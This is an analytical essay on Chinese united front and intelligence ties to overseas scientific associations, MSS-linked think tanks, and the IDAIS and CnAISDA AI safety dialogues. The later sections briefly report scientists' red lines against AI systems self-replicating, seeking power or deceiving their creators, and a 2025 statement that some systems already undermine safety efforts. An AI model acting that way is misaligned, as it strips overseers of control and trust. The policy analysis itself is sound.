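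Professional associations fit the model of co-optation less well. The founders of the association behind OuiCrea set it up in 2010 in response to a call from China's education ministry, so it did not need to be co-opted. The French entrepreneurs were looking for clients. Both groups were willing to help before most of the cultivation took place.

Yu's strongest example of a professional association in politics is the Utah chapter of a Chinese science and technology association. Le Taowen, a professor at Weber State University, became its president in 2002. He attended the CPPCC as an overseas delegate in 2008 and held posts in several other united front bodies. He also took Utah legislators to China, lobbied against a resolution condemning China's treatment of Uyghurs, and helped delay a ban on Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. His posts and lobbying are well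 documented, but Yu cites no request from a Chinese official that connects them, and Le may have acted without one.

### Whether the later studies can tell agents from networks

The station appointments that Joske and Bigey document are better evidence of work for the state than the website phrases CSET relied on. If an association has agreed to recruit for a Chinese city, there is little doubt that it does some work for the state. The agreement does not establish who controls the association's scientific meetings, or whether an ordinary member who comes for career advice has anything to do with recruitment. Bigey lists the appointments but does not reproduce the terms of the French contracts, so it is unclear how closely the clients supervise their stations.

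Bigey nonetheless calls the associations "proxies of the party-state" and applies his conclusions to all 20. That description suits a group that takes fees for finding scientists and thanks officials for their guidance, but it fits the France–China Energy Association less well, because that group's documented ties are attendance at federation events and agreements with local governments.

Yu's count is a useful estimate of how many groups the united front system can reach, but it does not show how many it controls. A shared event is weaker evidence of control than a contract, and a secondary organisation may have no direct contact with officials.

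### Three cases and what the courts established

If united front ties regularly led to technology theft, court cases would be the best place to find the connection. Yu presents three people as examples.

Yan Wengui was a rice geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture in Arkansas. In 2013 prosecutors charged him and Zhang Weiqiang with conspiring to steal rice seeds from Ventria Bioscience, a biotechnology company with a research facility in Kansas. Yu says the theft took place during a visit by a Chinese delegation that Yan had helped organise. Yan pleaded guilty in 2016 to making false statements about the plan to steal the seeds, and was sentenced to one year in prison. A jury later convicted Zhang of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

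Yan had substantial ties to the united front. The Overseas Chinese Affairs Office had appointed him to its committee of overseas expert advisers by 2008 and did so again in 2011, the year he became president of an association of Chinese soil and plant scientists. He also went on an official tour of Sichuan and attended a forum the office co-hosted. Yu argues that these connections gave Yan pathways that "ultimately aligned" with China's technology goals, but she does not show that a united front body sent the delegation, asked for the seeds or knew of the plan.

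In 2010 American authorities charged Huang Leping and her husband, who ran a technology company, over exports of high-speed analog-to-digital converters to a Chinese military electronics institute in Chongqing. These chips turn signals such as radar returns into digital data. Yu documents a settlement with the US Commerce Department that included a $300,000 civil penalty, of which $250,000 was suspended, and a suspended 12-year ban on exporting. Yu later refers to "convictions" in discussing Yan, Huang and their co-conspirators, but cites no guilty plea or verdict for Huang.

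Huang co-founded an association of emigrants from Wenzhou and became its president in 2009. In October 2008, around the time the alleged conspiracy began, she visited Chongqing with a delegation of Chinese American executives and met senior united front officials. The place and date are suggestive, but Yu offers no evidence that anyone at those meetings introduced her to the institute or discussed the order.

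The Association of Wenzhou PhDs USA has the closest link to recruitment. It served as a recruitment station for Wenzhou and one of its districts, and it reportedly received a list of potential members from two united front bodies. Its co-founder, Cao Guangzhi, worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Yu writes that Cao stole Autopilot's source code, but no court found that he did. Tesla sued Cao in 2019. He acknowledged copying source code to a personal cloud account but denied misusing it, and they settled in 2021.

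United front bodies therefore helped build the association, and a Chinese city used it to look for talent, but neither fact explains what happened to the code. Cao left Tesla for Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car company, and an engineer with his skills would hardly have needed a recruitment station to find that job.

In 2012 Yang Chunlai, a former head of the Association of Chinese-American Scientists and Engineers, admitted in court to stealing source code from a derivatives exchange company in Chicago. Fedasiuk and Weinstein, who mention the case, do not establish that the association, or any official who dealt with it, had a part in the crime.

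## Intelligence services and scholarly exchange

In 1939, when Zhou Enlai was in charge of the Party's foreign affairs, united front and intelligence work, he told it to nestle intelligence within the united front. Joske (2023) also quotes Zhou on "using the united front to push forth intelligence" in *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. United front officials spend years getting to know influential people outside the Party, and those contacts are useful to an intelligence officer looking for sources.

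Separate agencies now do united front work and intelligence work, which Joske regards as distinct but deliberately integrated. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, is one of the main recruiters of human sources, along with two bureaus of the People's Liberation Army.

### How they differ and where they overlap

United front work is usually more open than intelligence work. A returnee who accepts a post from united front officials usually knows that the Party is behind it, while someone who has lunch with an undercover intelligence officer may not know whom the officer works for. But UFWD officials sometimes travel abroad as staff of the China Overseas Friendship Association, which the department leads, and those posted to embassies seek clandestine contacts among Tibetan exiles. United front and intelligence work also have overlapping aims. Joske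 told Lee in *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West* that MSS operations focus mainly on building influence with foreign policymakers, although the ministry also collects information. The most reliable way to tell the two apart is therefore by which agency employs or controls someone, which outsiders often can't find out.

Joske's testimony describes several ways in which intelligence and united front work overlap. Intelligence agencies recruit united front figures, who tend to have good connections abroad and an ordinary reason to meet Chinese officials, as secret sources. The MSS secretly hosted receptions for delegates from abroad when they came to the main united front assembly, evidently the CPPCC. MSS and military officers have posed as UFWD officials, and both services run bodies that look like united front organisations but have undercover officers on staff.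 In the late 1990s, a senior MSS officer recommended in writing that China use united front networks to influence the US Congress. The testimony covers this in a few lines, mostly without names, and refers readers to Joske's book for the evidence.

In May 2023 the Justice Department indicted Liang Litang, a Massachusetts man, for allegedly giving the UFWD and China's police ministry information about dissidents and pro-Taiwan community groups in Boston. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited the indictment that year as a sign that the UFWD and the security services may rely on the same human source. The case did not involve science, and it is now weak support for that view because a federal jury acquitted Liang in February 2025.

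Court records are a poor guide to influence work. *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise*, a review in The National Interest, quotes Joske as saying that influence operations "almost never lead to prosecutions", which gives ambitious counterintelligence officers little reason to pursue them. An undercover officer who tells a visiting professor that China will liberalise has probably broken no law that a foreign court could enforce.

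### The China Reform Forum

Joske's book *Spies and Lies: How China's Greatest Covert Operations Fooled the World* (2022) is largely about front bodies of this kind. Its central case is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank founded in 1994 that presented itself as reform-minded and close to China's leaders. Joske concluded that the MSS's Social Investigation Bureau had run the forum from the start (interview with Kuo, 2023). The bureau specialised in influencing elites and often recruited from networks that the UFWD and other agencies had built.

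Much of the forum's visible activity would now be called Track II dialogue. From 1998 it held an annual conference on economics and security with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does a lot of defence work. RAND's *China, the United States, and the Global Economy* contains the papers from the second conference, and RAND (2005) contains those from the sixth.

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also held joint conferences with the forum. The programme for one in Beijing in April 2005 lists sessions on political trends, conflict scenarios and how to avoid a war (Carnegie Endowment's *Preventing and Resolving Conflict Across Taiwan Strait* (2005)). The American speakers were Michael Swaine and Ashley Tellis of Carnegie and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. Other speakers came from China's National Defense University and the Central Party School,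 which trains senior officials. General Motors paid for another conference that November, on American perceptions of China's rise (Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Policy Toward China* (2005)).

Ding Kuisong, the forum's vice-chairman, opened the April conference and chaired its first session. Joske identifies Ding as a career MSS officer. American embassy cables released by WikiLeaks record Ding telling diplomats that China would inevitably go through gradual democratic reform and would have to reckon with the Tiananmen massacre. Other undercover officers at the forum also became embassy sources, and dozens of cables quote them. Ding kept his MSS posts after the cables came out, which Joske takes as a sign that his superiors had approved of what he said.

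Joske told Kuo that the officers behind the forum also ran secret sources in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the foreign scholars they met. If so, an ordinary conference could also help them decide whom to approach later. In the interview, he did not name the scholars or say whether any of the attempts worked.

The book describes similar arrangements elsewhere. In the 1980s the financier George Soros set up a fund to support civil society in China, and the fund had to take a Chinese partner. *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, a review by Ku (2023), describes the partner as a front group led by a senior MSS agent. Soros has spoken publicly about the takeover of the fund. In 1993 a Chinese think tank invited Bob Hawke, a former Australian prime minister, to Beijing, and its secretary general went into business with him. Joske says the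 think tank was working with the MSS. He also describes undercover officers meeting leading American specialists on China through the U.S.-China Policy Foundation, whose members did not know that they were introducing intelligence officers.

### What ties the forum to the MSS

Joske's main evidence is that numerous MSS officers appear among the forum's leaders and scholars. He first worked out the MSS's structure, officers and known front organisations, then looked for the same names elsewhere. Two magazines and two front groups that the Social Investigation Bureau controlled had also once used the forum's address in government registration records. A shared address alone would prove little, since unrelated organisations can use the same building, but it is more persuasive alongside the overlap in staff.

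His sources include memoirs, old court cases, Chinese documents and interviews with retired intelligence officers. Some readers will be unable to check the interviews, but more than 60 pages of endnotes cover the other sources. Reviewers who dispute his conclusions mostly accept this part of the work. Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, thinks the book's account of how deeply the MSS penetrated high-level exchanges is well supported. Michael Jensen, who teaches national security at the University of Canberra, writes in a review for The Cipher Brief that American intelligence agencies already knew of the ministry's part in promoting the idea of a peaceful rise (Jensen, in *Spies and Lies*).

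The forum resembled a united front body, but its best-known foreign partners were American institutions and experts, most of whom had no Chinese family ties. Under the narrow definition, it was an intelligence front that used united front methods. It could easily have invited someone like Hughes, the invented British researcher.

### The idea of China's "peaceful rise"

Joske also credits the forum with originating the theory of China's "peaceful rise", the claim that China would become a great power by joining the world economy, without upsetting the international order or dominating its neighbours. The forum's chairman, Zheng Bijian, set out the idea on 3 November 2003 at the Boao Forum for Asia, a gathering of business and political leaders. Joske sees Zheng as a figurehead chosen by the MSS, and the theory as a deception meant to persuade foreigners that China would rise peacefully and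 gradually liberalise.

*The Rise and Descent of "Peaceful Rise"* (Suettinger, 2004), written long before the book, gives the idea a more ordinary history. It reports that the idea was already circulating among Chinese academics and think tanks, especially in Shanghai. Zheng took it up after a trip to the United States in late 2002, where he found people worried that China would either threaten American security or collapse. He was also an important figure in his own right, having been a senior official in the Propaganda Department and helped run the Central Party School under Hu Jintao, later China's president. While at the school, he travelled to Europe to study how communist parties had become social democratic ones, which gave foreigners some reason to take him for a reformer.

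Premier Wen Jiabao used the phrase at Harvard in December 2003, and Hu used it later that month. But in April 2004 the leadership decided to stop using it in public. Suettinger offers three possible reasons: China did not want to rule out force against Taiwan, scholars had found weaknesses in the theory, and Hu and Wen were competing with former president Jiang Zemin over foreign policy. He cautions that nobody outside the leadership knew the reason.

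Chinese scholars openly criticised the theory, and the Party's top leaders had dropped the slogan within six months, which does not fit easily with a scheme that the MSS designed and the leadership directed from the start. The history does fit a looser version of Joske's argument, in which the MSS gave an existing idea a platform and used it on foreigners. Glaser and Medeiros argue that the switch to "peaceful development" mainly changed the wording and left China's strategy of reassuring other countries intact. They also treat the episode as an example of how think tanks outside the central government could shape policy, though it is a poor example if Joske is right about who ran the China Reform Forum.

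Zheng kept promoting the phrase abroad after the leaders had stopped using it. In 2005 he wrote an article on it for *Foreign Affairs*, and Brookings published a collection of his speeches, *China's Peaceful Rise*, which assured readers that the rise was "by no means a peril". This could have been the continuation of a covert operation, but an author defending his best-known idea would have done the same. Although the MSS's role was hidden, the purpose was fairly open, and Suettinger had already described the concept as something of a propaganda campaign to calm foreign fears.

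### How far it changed foreign policy

Kerry Brown, a British China scholar, is the most critical of the reviewers. In *China's greatest enemy*, Brown (2022) accepts that Joske is a sincere and capable researcher but complains that he avoids asking whether the operations worked. Brown remembers China's influence campaigns of the 2000s as chaotic and clumsy. He adds that diplomats in the United States and elsewhere pushed back against the idea of China's "peaceful rise", and that there were good reasons in the 1980s to think China might liberalise, regardless of what its spies said. He also cites China's poor relations with the West today as evidence that the operations failed. That last point is weaker, because an operation could have worked for a decade before its effects wore off.

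Ku accepts that Washington stuck to engagement with China for too long, but doubts that it would have changed course sooner without the MSS. In the early 2000s China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea and had not begun regular incursions around the islands it disputes with Japan. The United States was also occupied with terrorism and two wars. American officials therefore had their own reasons to believe that China would rise peacefully, and some evidence for it. Jensen likewise finds little evidence that the outreach produced concrete policies that favoured China to the detriment of the United States or Australia. He adds that diplomats who met undercover officers may have been collecting intelligence themselves.

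Joske did give Kuo an example of an effect, three months after Brown's review. He said the American policy of urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order was partly a response to contact with the forum. Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, introduced the policy in a speech on 21 September 2005. The text supports Joske's account of the forum's access. In *Remarks to National Committee on U.S.-China Relations*, Zoellick (2005) introduces Zheng as chair of the China Reform Forum, calls him thoughtful, and mentions many hours of talks in Beijing and Washington.

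In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Zoellick said the speech grew out of an official strategic dialogue with the Chinese diplomat Dai Bingguo, and that he was replying to Zheng's article. By then, he recalled, seven presidents had spent more than 30 years trying to bring China into the international system. That policy was about two decades old when the forum was founded. The speech's title was a question about where China was heading, and its main idea placed new expectations on Beijing, so it did not simply endorse Zheng's message.

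The forum thus gained access to a senior official and helped prompt a well-known speech. To show that the forum changed policy, Joske would need further evidence, such as a memo in which an official dropped a tougher recommendation after talking to Zheng or Ding. The interviews and reviews mention no such document.

### An institute whose affiliation is known

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large Beijing think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). According to a review in the Hamiltonian Journal, the ministry calls it the 11th Bureau internally, though that name may be out of date. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2023) describes a major reorganisation of the ministry in 2018.

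CICIR studies every region of the world but concentrates on the United States. The Open Source Center, a US government unit that monitors foreign media, found in its *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) that Chinese media rarely acknowledge the institute's link to the MSS. Foreign institutions often mention it. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates articles from CICIR's journal, tells readers that the institute comes under the MSS. The American Chamber of Commerce in China said the same in 2020 when it invited its members to meet CICIR's president, Yuan Peng (AmCham China, 2020).

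The Commission nonetheless calls CICIR an MSS front that engages foreign scholars to influence policy debates. "Front" suggests a hidden owner, so the term fits the China Reform Forum better. Both institutions were represented at the 2005 Taiwan conference, where Yuan spoke in the session that Ding chaired. An American participant who knew about CICIR could have treated Yuan's remarks with caution, but would have had much less reason to be wary of Ding.

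Foreign hosts usually describe in general terms what they gain from CICIR. The American chamber called it one of China's most influential civilian institutions for international studies, and wanted to exchange views on relations between the two countries. The New Zealand Contemporary China Research Centre's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CI-CIR)* reports that a roundtable with a visiting delegation let scholars discuss a range of issues. In October 2023, Asia Centre hosted a CICIR vice-president and three Europe specialists for two hours of talks, mainly about China and Europe (Asia Centre, 2023). Notices like these are written to be polite, and none mentions anything the hosts learned.

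Ku argues more directly for such meetings, saying that the United States needs as much information from China and exchange with it as possible, and would lose too much by cutting off contact just to avoid MSS fronts. He recommends applying an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese participants say. That is easier with CICIR, whose staff also take part in AI dialogues, because other participants can learn of its MSS affiliation beforehand. They can treat assurances about Beijing's intentions as a message the ministry may want to send, and decide in advance what not to discuss. They still can't tell from the affiliation whether a particular researcher also recruits sources, so an invitation to a private follow-up meeting or an offer of paid consulting calls for more care than a question asked in front of the whole room.

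## AI safety dialogues between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known meetings at which Chinese and foreign scientists discuss how to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. By April 2026 there had been five meetings, and participants had signed a joint statement at each.

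The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The series' Chinese partners are universities and laboratories whose ties to the state are easy to look up. The China Reform Forum, by contrast, was a Chinese organisation that, if Joske is right, hid its link to the Ministry of State Security.

### Who runs the series and who pays

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, then joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

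The grants on public record come from American foundations. Good Ventures lists two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy, both recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's grants page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026. IDAIS states the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. It is unclear who paid for the two meetings in China, though local partners may have covered some of the costs.

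### What the scientists asked for

The first statement was the most general, calling for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. It came from a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research centre, also records what individual founders wanted. Bengio thought developers should have to show that their approach was safe both before training a system and before releasing it.

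In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI development. In the wording quoted by Silicon UK, no system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Systems should also not seek undue power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories compared the task to the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped avert nuclear war.

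The Venice meeting in September 2024, held with the Berggruen Institute, dealt with how to enforce such limits. Its participants called AI safety a "global public good" and made three proposals:

- agreements and institutions that would let countries coordinate in an AI emergency
- a framework under which developers must show their own national authorities that a system will not cross red lines like those from Beijing
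- more money for safety research, including ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, suggests that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. Its subject was AI systems that deceive people. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had described the most serious risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The signatories asked for mandatory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems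 that are safe by design.

The London meeting, at the Royal Society in April 2026, turned to people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The participants predicted that criminals and other non-state groups with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They said a legal agreement should set these levels because voluntary promises were not enough. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and for developers to study how to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data. They gave China and the United States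 a particular responsibility for coordinating these measures.

Chinese participation grew after the first meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories from Chinese institutions or companies as four of about 20 at Oxford, 13 of about 25 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice, and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Most of these signatories were academics or laboratory researchers, but the Beijing list includes the founder of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. Western signatories have included a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic. The four founders all signed in London, along with other scientists and governance experts.

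### How they write a statement

The organisers publish little about how the statements are drafted. In Venice, the text was based on the first day's discussions, and on the second day the scientists presented it to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In Beijing and Shanghai, they took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the London participants drafted and signed their statement over the three days of the conference.

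The London text is well over a thousand words long and makes detailed technical recommendations, so somebody probably prepared material in advance. Safe AI Forum staff have signed most of the statements, which suggests that the organisers contribute to the content. Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, and met Yao. Published accounts of the trip describe talks about AI safety in general and do not mention a draft. It isn't public whether any Chinese participant needs approval from an employer or an official before signing.

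The Chinese and English versions of the London text differ slightly. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while in the Chinese it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese version defines them as people acting without a government's authorisation. The difference in figures looks like a translation error, since neither side gains anything from it. It suggests that nobody compared the two versions line by line, as diplomats would with a treaty.

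### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, several of the Chinese participants helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and others have set up since late 2023 to study and test advanced AI.

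CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from a Tsinghua institute, names the eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
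- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

None of CnAISDA's eight members is part of the UFWD. CCID is the most surprising member because it has little record in AI safety. It comes under the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, such as the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the fullest study of CnAISDA, suggests that CCID may provide administrative support or may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

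The government backs CnAISDA, but it is unclear which ministry, if any, supervises the network. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's main public advocate, wrote at the launch that it had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the same at a conference. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose founder signed that month's IDAIS statement, described this as the first public confirmation by an official.

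Singer and colleagues conclude that the backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Much of their evidence comes from how CnAISDA works. It debuted abroad, had a website only in English, and had no staff or budget of its own that they could find. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models itself. Meinhardt and Webster's earlier *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quoted the website's statement that the group represented China in dialogue with institutes elsewhere. These facts are good evidence of CnAISDA's purpose but weaker evidence of what senior officials privately think about AI risk, because a government worried about the danger might also begin with an inexpensive network.

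The launch document shows some of the same concern with a foreign audience. In the English version, CnAISDA proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten humanity. The Chinese version proposes early warning but doesn't mention thresholds, which would commit someone to a number or a test. CnAISDA's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the change of order may be deliberate. The missing thresholds could be deliberate too, although translators make mistakes, as they did in the London statement.

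### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's first large event after Paris was a three-hour session at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. None of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The session also released a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had first signed in December 2024. Companies now promised to take part in international dialogue on AI safety and to assess more carefully how people might abuse their systems in high-risk situations. But the revised text dropped a reference to AI agents and robots, and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies were supposed to prevent. Concordia AI counted five new signatories beyond the original 17. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious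 About AI Safety?*, a commentary by the three people who wrote the Carnegie paper, reported instead that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the second round. The two accounts may differ over whether 2024 signatories also had to endorse the new version.

China kept a lower profile at the next international summit, in India in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller delegation than in Paris, fewer announcements, and speeches that mostly repeated earlier positions. In March, CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, whose researchers presented work on how countries could design agreements on extreme AI risks and check that others were complying (I-AIIG, 2026).

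At the World AI Conference in July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door workshop on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened by describing his team's progress on automated safety testing and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and the erosion of people's thinking. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how well developers manage safety. The workshop was more technical than the Paris launch, but the members had done the technical work, and CnAISDA's own contribution was to bring people together.

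### Posts that official pages record

The Chinese scientists in these meetings have many ties to the state, most of which their institutions publish. Yao is typical of the most senior returnees. According to his official biography, he was born in Shanghai, took degrees in Taiwan and the United States, and taught at Princeton until 2004, when he moved to Tsinghua full time. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of both an institute for information sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua. IDAIS also lists him as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the partners for the Shanghai meeting.

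Zhang, the other Chinese founder, was president of the search company Baidu before setting up an AI institute at Tsinghua. The university describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for people without Chinese citizenship. Although he works in Beijing, his position under the Regulations is therefore closer to that of Tan, the invented Canadian of Chinese descent, than to Lin's.

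Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, has the most direct official links. Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college he leads, lists these posts among others:

- counsellor to the State Council
- director of the national expert committee on AI governance
- member of the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology
- adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University
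- non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution

The counsellor post deserves the most attention because Chinese governments have traditionally used such posts to draw on respected people from outside the Party. An analyst using a broad definition of united front work could well include it. Xue's post at the science association, which runs the Haizhi recruitment plan, might also count. Neither post shows that anyone told him what to say at IDAIS. The same page also links him to Brookings, which few people would take as proof that Brookings directs him.

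Other participants come from organisations that depend on the state in different ways. BAAI has government backing, and in March 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The listing does not forbid scientific conversation, but it may make some Americans wary of talking to BAAI. Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry, and her Tsinghua centre takes part in separate security dialogues between policy institutes.

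No public evidence has come to light that the UFWD took part in IDAIS or CnAISDA, but the search was small. A web search found no position for Yao in the UFWD, the WRSA or the CPPCC. A search for Xue covered only the WRSA and found no position there. No similar search was done for anyone else on the lists, so these results cannot rule out positions among the several dozen Chinese signatories and attendees.

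The absence of united front posts from an official biography is still some evidence that the person holds none, because universities often publicise them. In April 2024 Fudan University announced that the UFWD had reappointed two of its professors to a panel of 179 non-Party experts, which includes a science and technology group. Fudan added that one of them, Tian Mei, was also a vice-president of the Shanghai WRSA and a member of the city's political consultative conference. The university evidently saw these posts as honours. Xue's page lists no similar honour, and there is no obvious reason to leave one out, though the list ends with "and others".

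Tsinghua University told the 2015 united front conference about its database of representative persons. Its officials may well keep records on Yao, Xue and their Tsinghua colleagues, even if they hold no post. Such records would be ordinary for eminent scientists in China, even if IDAIS had never existed.

### Did the scientists move Chinese policy?

Singer and colleagues credit CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts who had worried about catastrophic AI risks for years and wanted their government to act. Earlier events give this view some support. Concern appeared among technical experts in the late 2010s. In 2021 the national expert committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms under which AI should always remain under human control. In May 2023, before IDAIS existed, leading Chinese academics joined Western scientists in signing a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human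 extinction.

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups seem to have competed to become China's equivalent. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. That month Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about another network that resembled an institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. This looks more like lobbying by experts than a plan from above, though officials could have let the groups compete before choosing a format that included most of them.

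Some of the scientists have warned about AI as bluntly in China as they have abroad. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Because he has raised extinction at home too, his warning is harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

Policy then moved partly in their direction. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposals for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American research group worried about extinction from AI, collected official Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection includes a call to make sure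 that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

It is much harder to show that the scientists caused these changes. The official explanation of the 2024 decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and did not single out catastrophic risk. The academic who briefed the Politburo in 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a former university president who is not on any IDAIS list up to that year. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human control. He had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. The ideas may have spread beyond the IDAIS group by then, but Zheng could equally have arrived at them on his own or found them in the international research literature.

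The clearest sign of the dialogue's influence is at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. These overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines of 2024, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. The laboratory later tested 18 models against the framework. This shows that the dialogue's ideas are in use inside China, but the framework does not bind other developers.

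Ideas also travelled from Chinese participants to foreign ones. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the Venice statement made this its central idea. Premier Li Qiang has since called AI itself an international public good, which he says China should help developing countries obtain. The scientists wanted countries to share the work of making AI safe, whereas Li is mainly talking about sharing AI's benefits.

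### What Beijing gains abroad

The Chinese government has reasons to support these scientists that have little to do with extinction risk. When AI safety institutes elsewhere formed an international network in 2024, China had no equivalent body and was not a founding member. CnAISDA gave China an organisation that could ask to join such discussions, with a Turing Award winner to introduce it. Officials did not have to impose new rules on Chinese developers to get this.

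Meetings with foreign scientists also give Chinese officials good publicity. In July 2025, on what appears to have been his first visit to China, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton joined Yao and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries report agreement on the need to balance progress with safety but do not specify which risks were discussed. Hinton probably raised loss of control, a major theme of his public speeches that week. The officials gained a prominent foreigner's endorsement of cooperation with China, and may also have learned from the discussions.

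Beijing has put much more visible effort into its wider AI diplomacy. In 2025 Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai, and strongly emphasised spreading AI to poorer countries. Xi himself gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* describes the event as a chance for Beijing to offer an alternative model of AI development. Chinese scientists who already appear beside Bengio and Hinton are useful to that effort whether or not anyone instructs them.

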